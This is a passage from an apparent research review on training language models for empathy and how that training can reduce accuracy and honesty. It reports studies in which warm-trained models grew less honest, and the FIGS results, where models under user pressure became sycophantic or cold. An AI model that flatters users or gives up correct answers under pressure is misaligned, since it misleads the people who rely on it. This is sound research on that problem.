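| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest with uniform warmth and did better when the tone varied. With only 125 questions, the 7-point difference between the two DeepSeek versions could easily be chance, but the 29-point difference for Qwen could not. The replies may have differed in substance as well as tone, since GPT-4o wrote them from scratch. In the ShareGPT runs, however, the warm models scored higher for honesty than the models trained on unaltered replies.

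The gain in empathy was also smaller with the task-matched data. Llama's score on a test of replies to mental health questions rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after training on the warm ShareGPT replies, but only to 3.61 after training on the warm task-matched ones. The model may have kept some of its accuracy because its style changed less.

Matching tone to task also leaves out the hardest case, a user who is both upset and mistaken. It teaches a model to be direct about facts and warm about feelings, but this user needs both in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though neither group has tried this.

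Current models still have difficulty combining warmth with accuracy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a particular answer. The models tended to give in or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become cold. The conversations were deliberately harder than usual, as the researchers often chose scenarios that another model had already failed. They also cite work in which training on carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy.

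### What follows for an empathy criterion

In the original study, the warm training replies were meant to keep all the facts. A judge using a rubric for both empathy and accuracy could have correctly given most of them high marks on both. The models trained on these replies still made more mistakes on other questions. If reinforcement learning has the same effect, a rubric for empathy could reduce accuracy even with a perfect judge, because the errors would appear on prompts that the rubric never scored.

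This is an inference, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not use a rubric or a reward in training. Their result applies most directly to the imitation stage of a system such as Kardia-R1, since that stage produced most of Kardia-R1's gain in empathy.

Reinforcement learning could damage accuracy less than imitation does if training includes factual questions and the rubric checks accuracy, because the policy then loses reward whenever warmth leads it to a wrong answer. Imitation provides no such correction. But reinforcement learning could also do more damage, because it can keep increasing warmth as long as the score rises. RLVER's small loss on mathematics problems is only weak evidence against such damage, because the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also did about as well on mathematics as before.

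How a developer defines empathy may also affect how much accuracy a model loses. Pulipaka and colleagues score validation by whether a reply acknowledges what the user shared, represents it accurately and leaves decisions to the user. A reply to the message about the sister would pass if it said that the remark stung, but fail if it called the user traumatised. None of these rules rewards agreement or general friendliness, but nobody has tested whether training on them would preserve accuracy.

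Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty declined, and resistance to sycophancy fell slightly. They describe the experiment as preliminary. They did only one run with one reward, so the results can't show whether the declines came from rewarding empathy or from further training in general. They raised the same objection to the warmth study.
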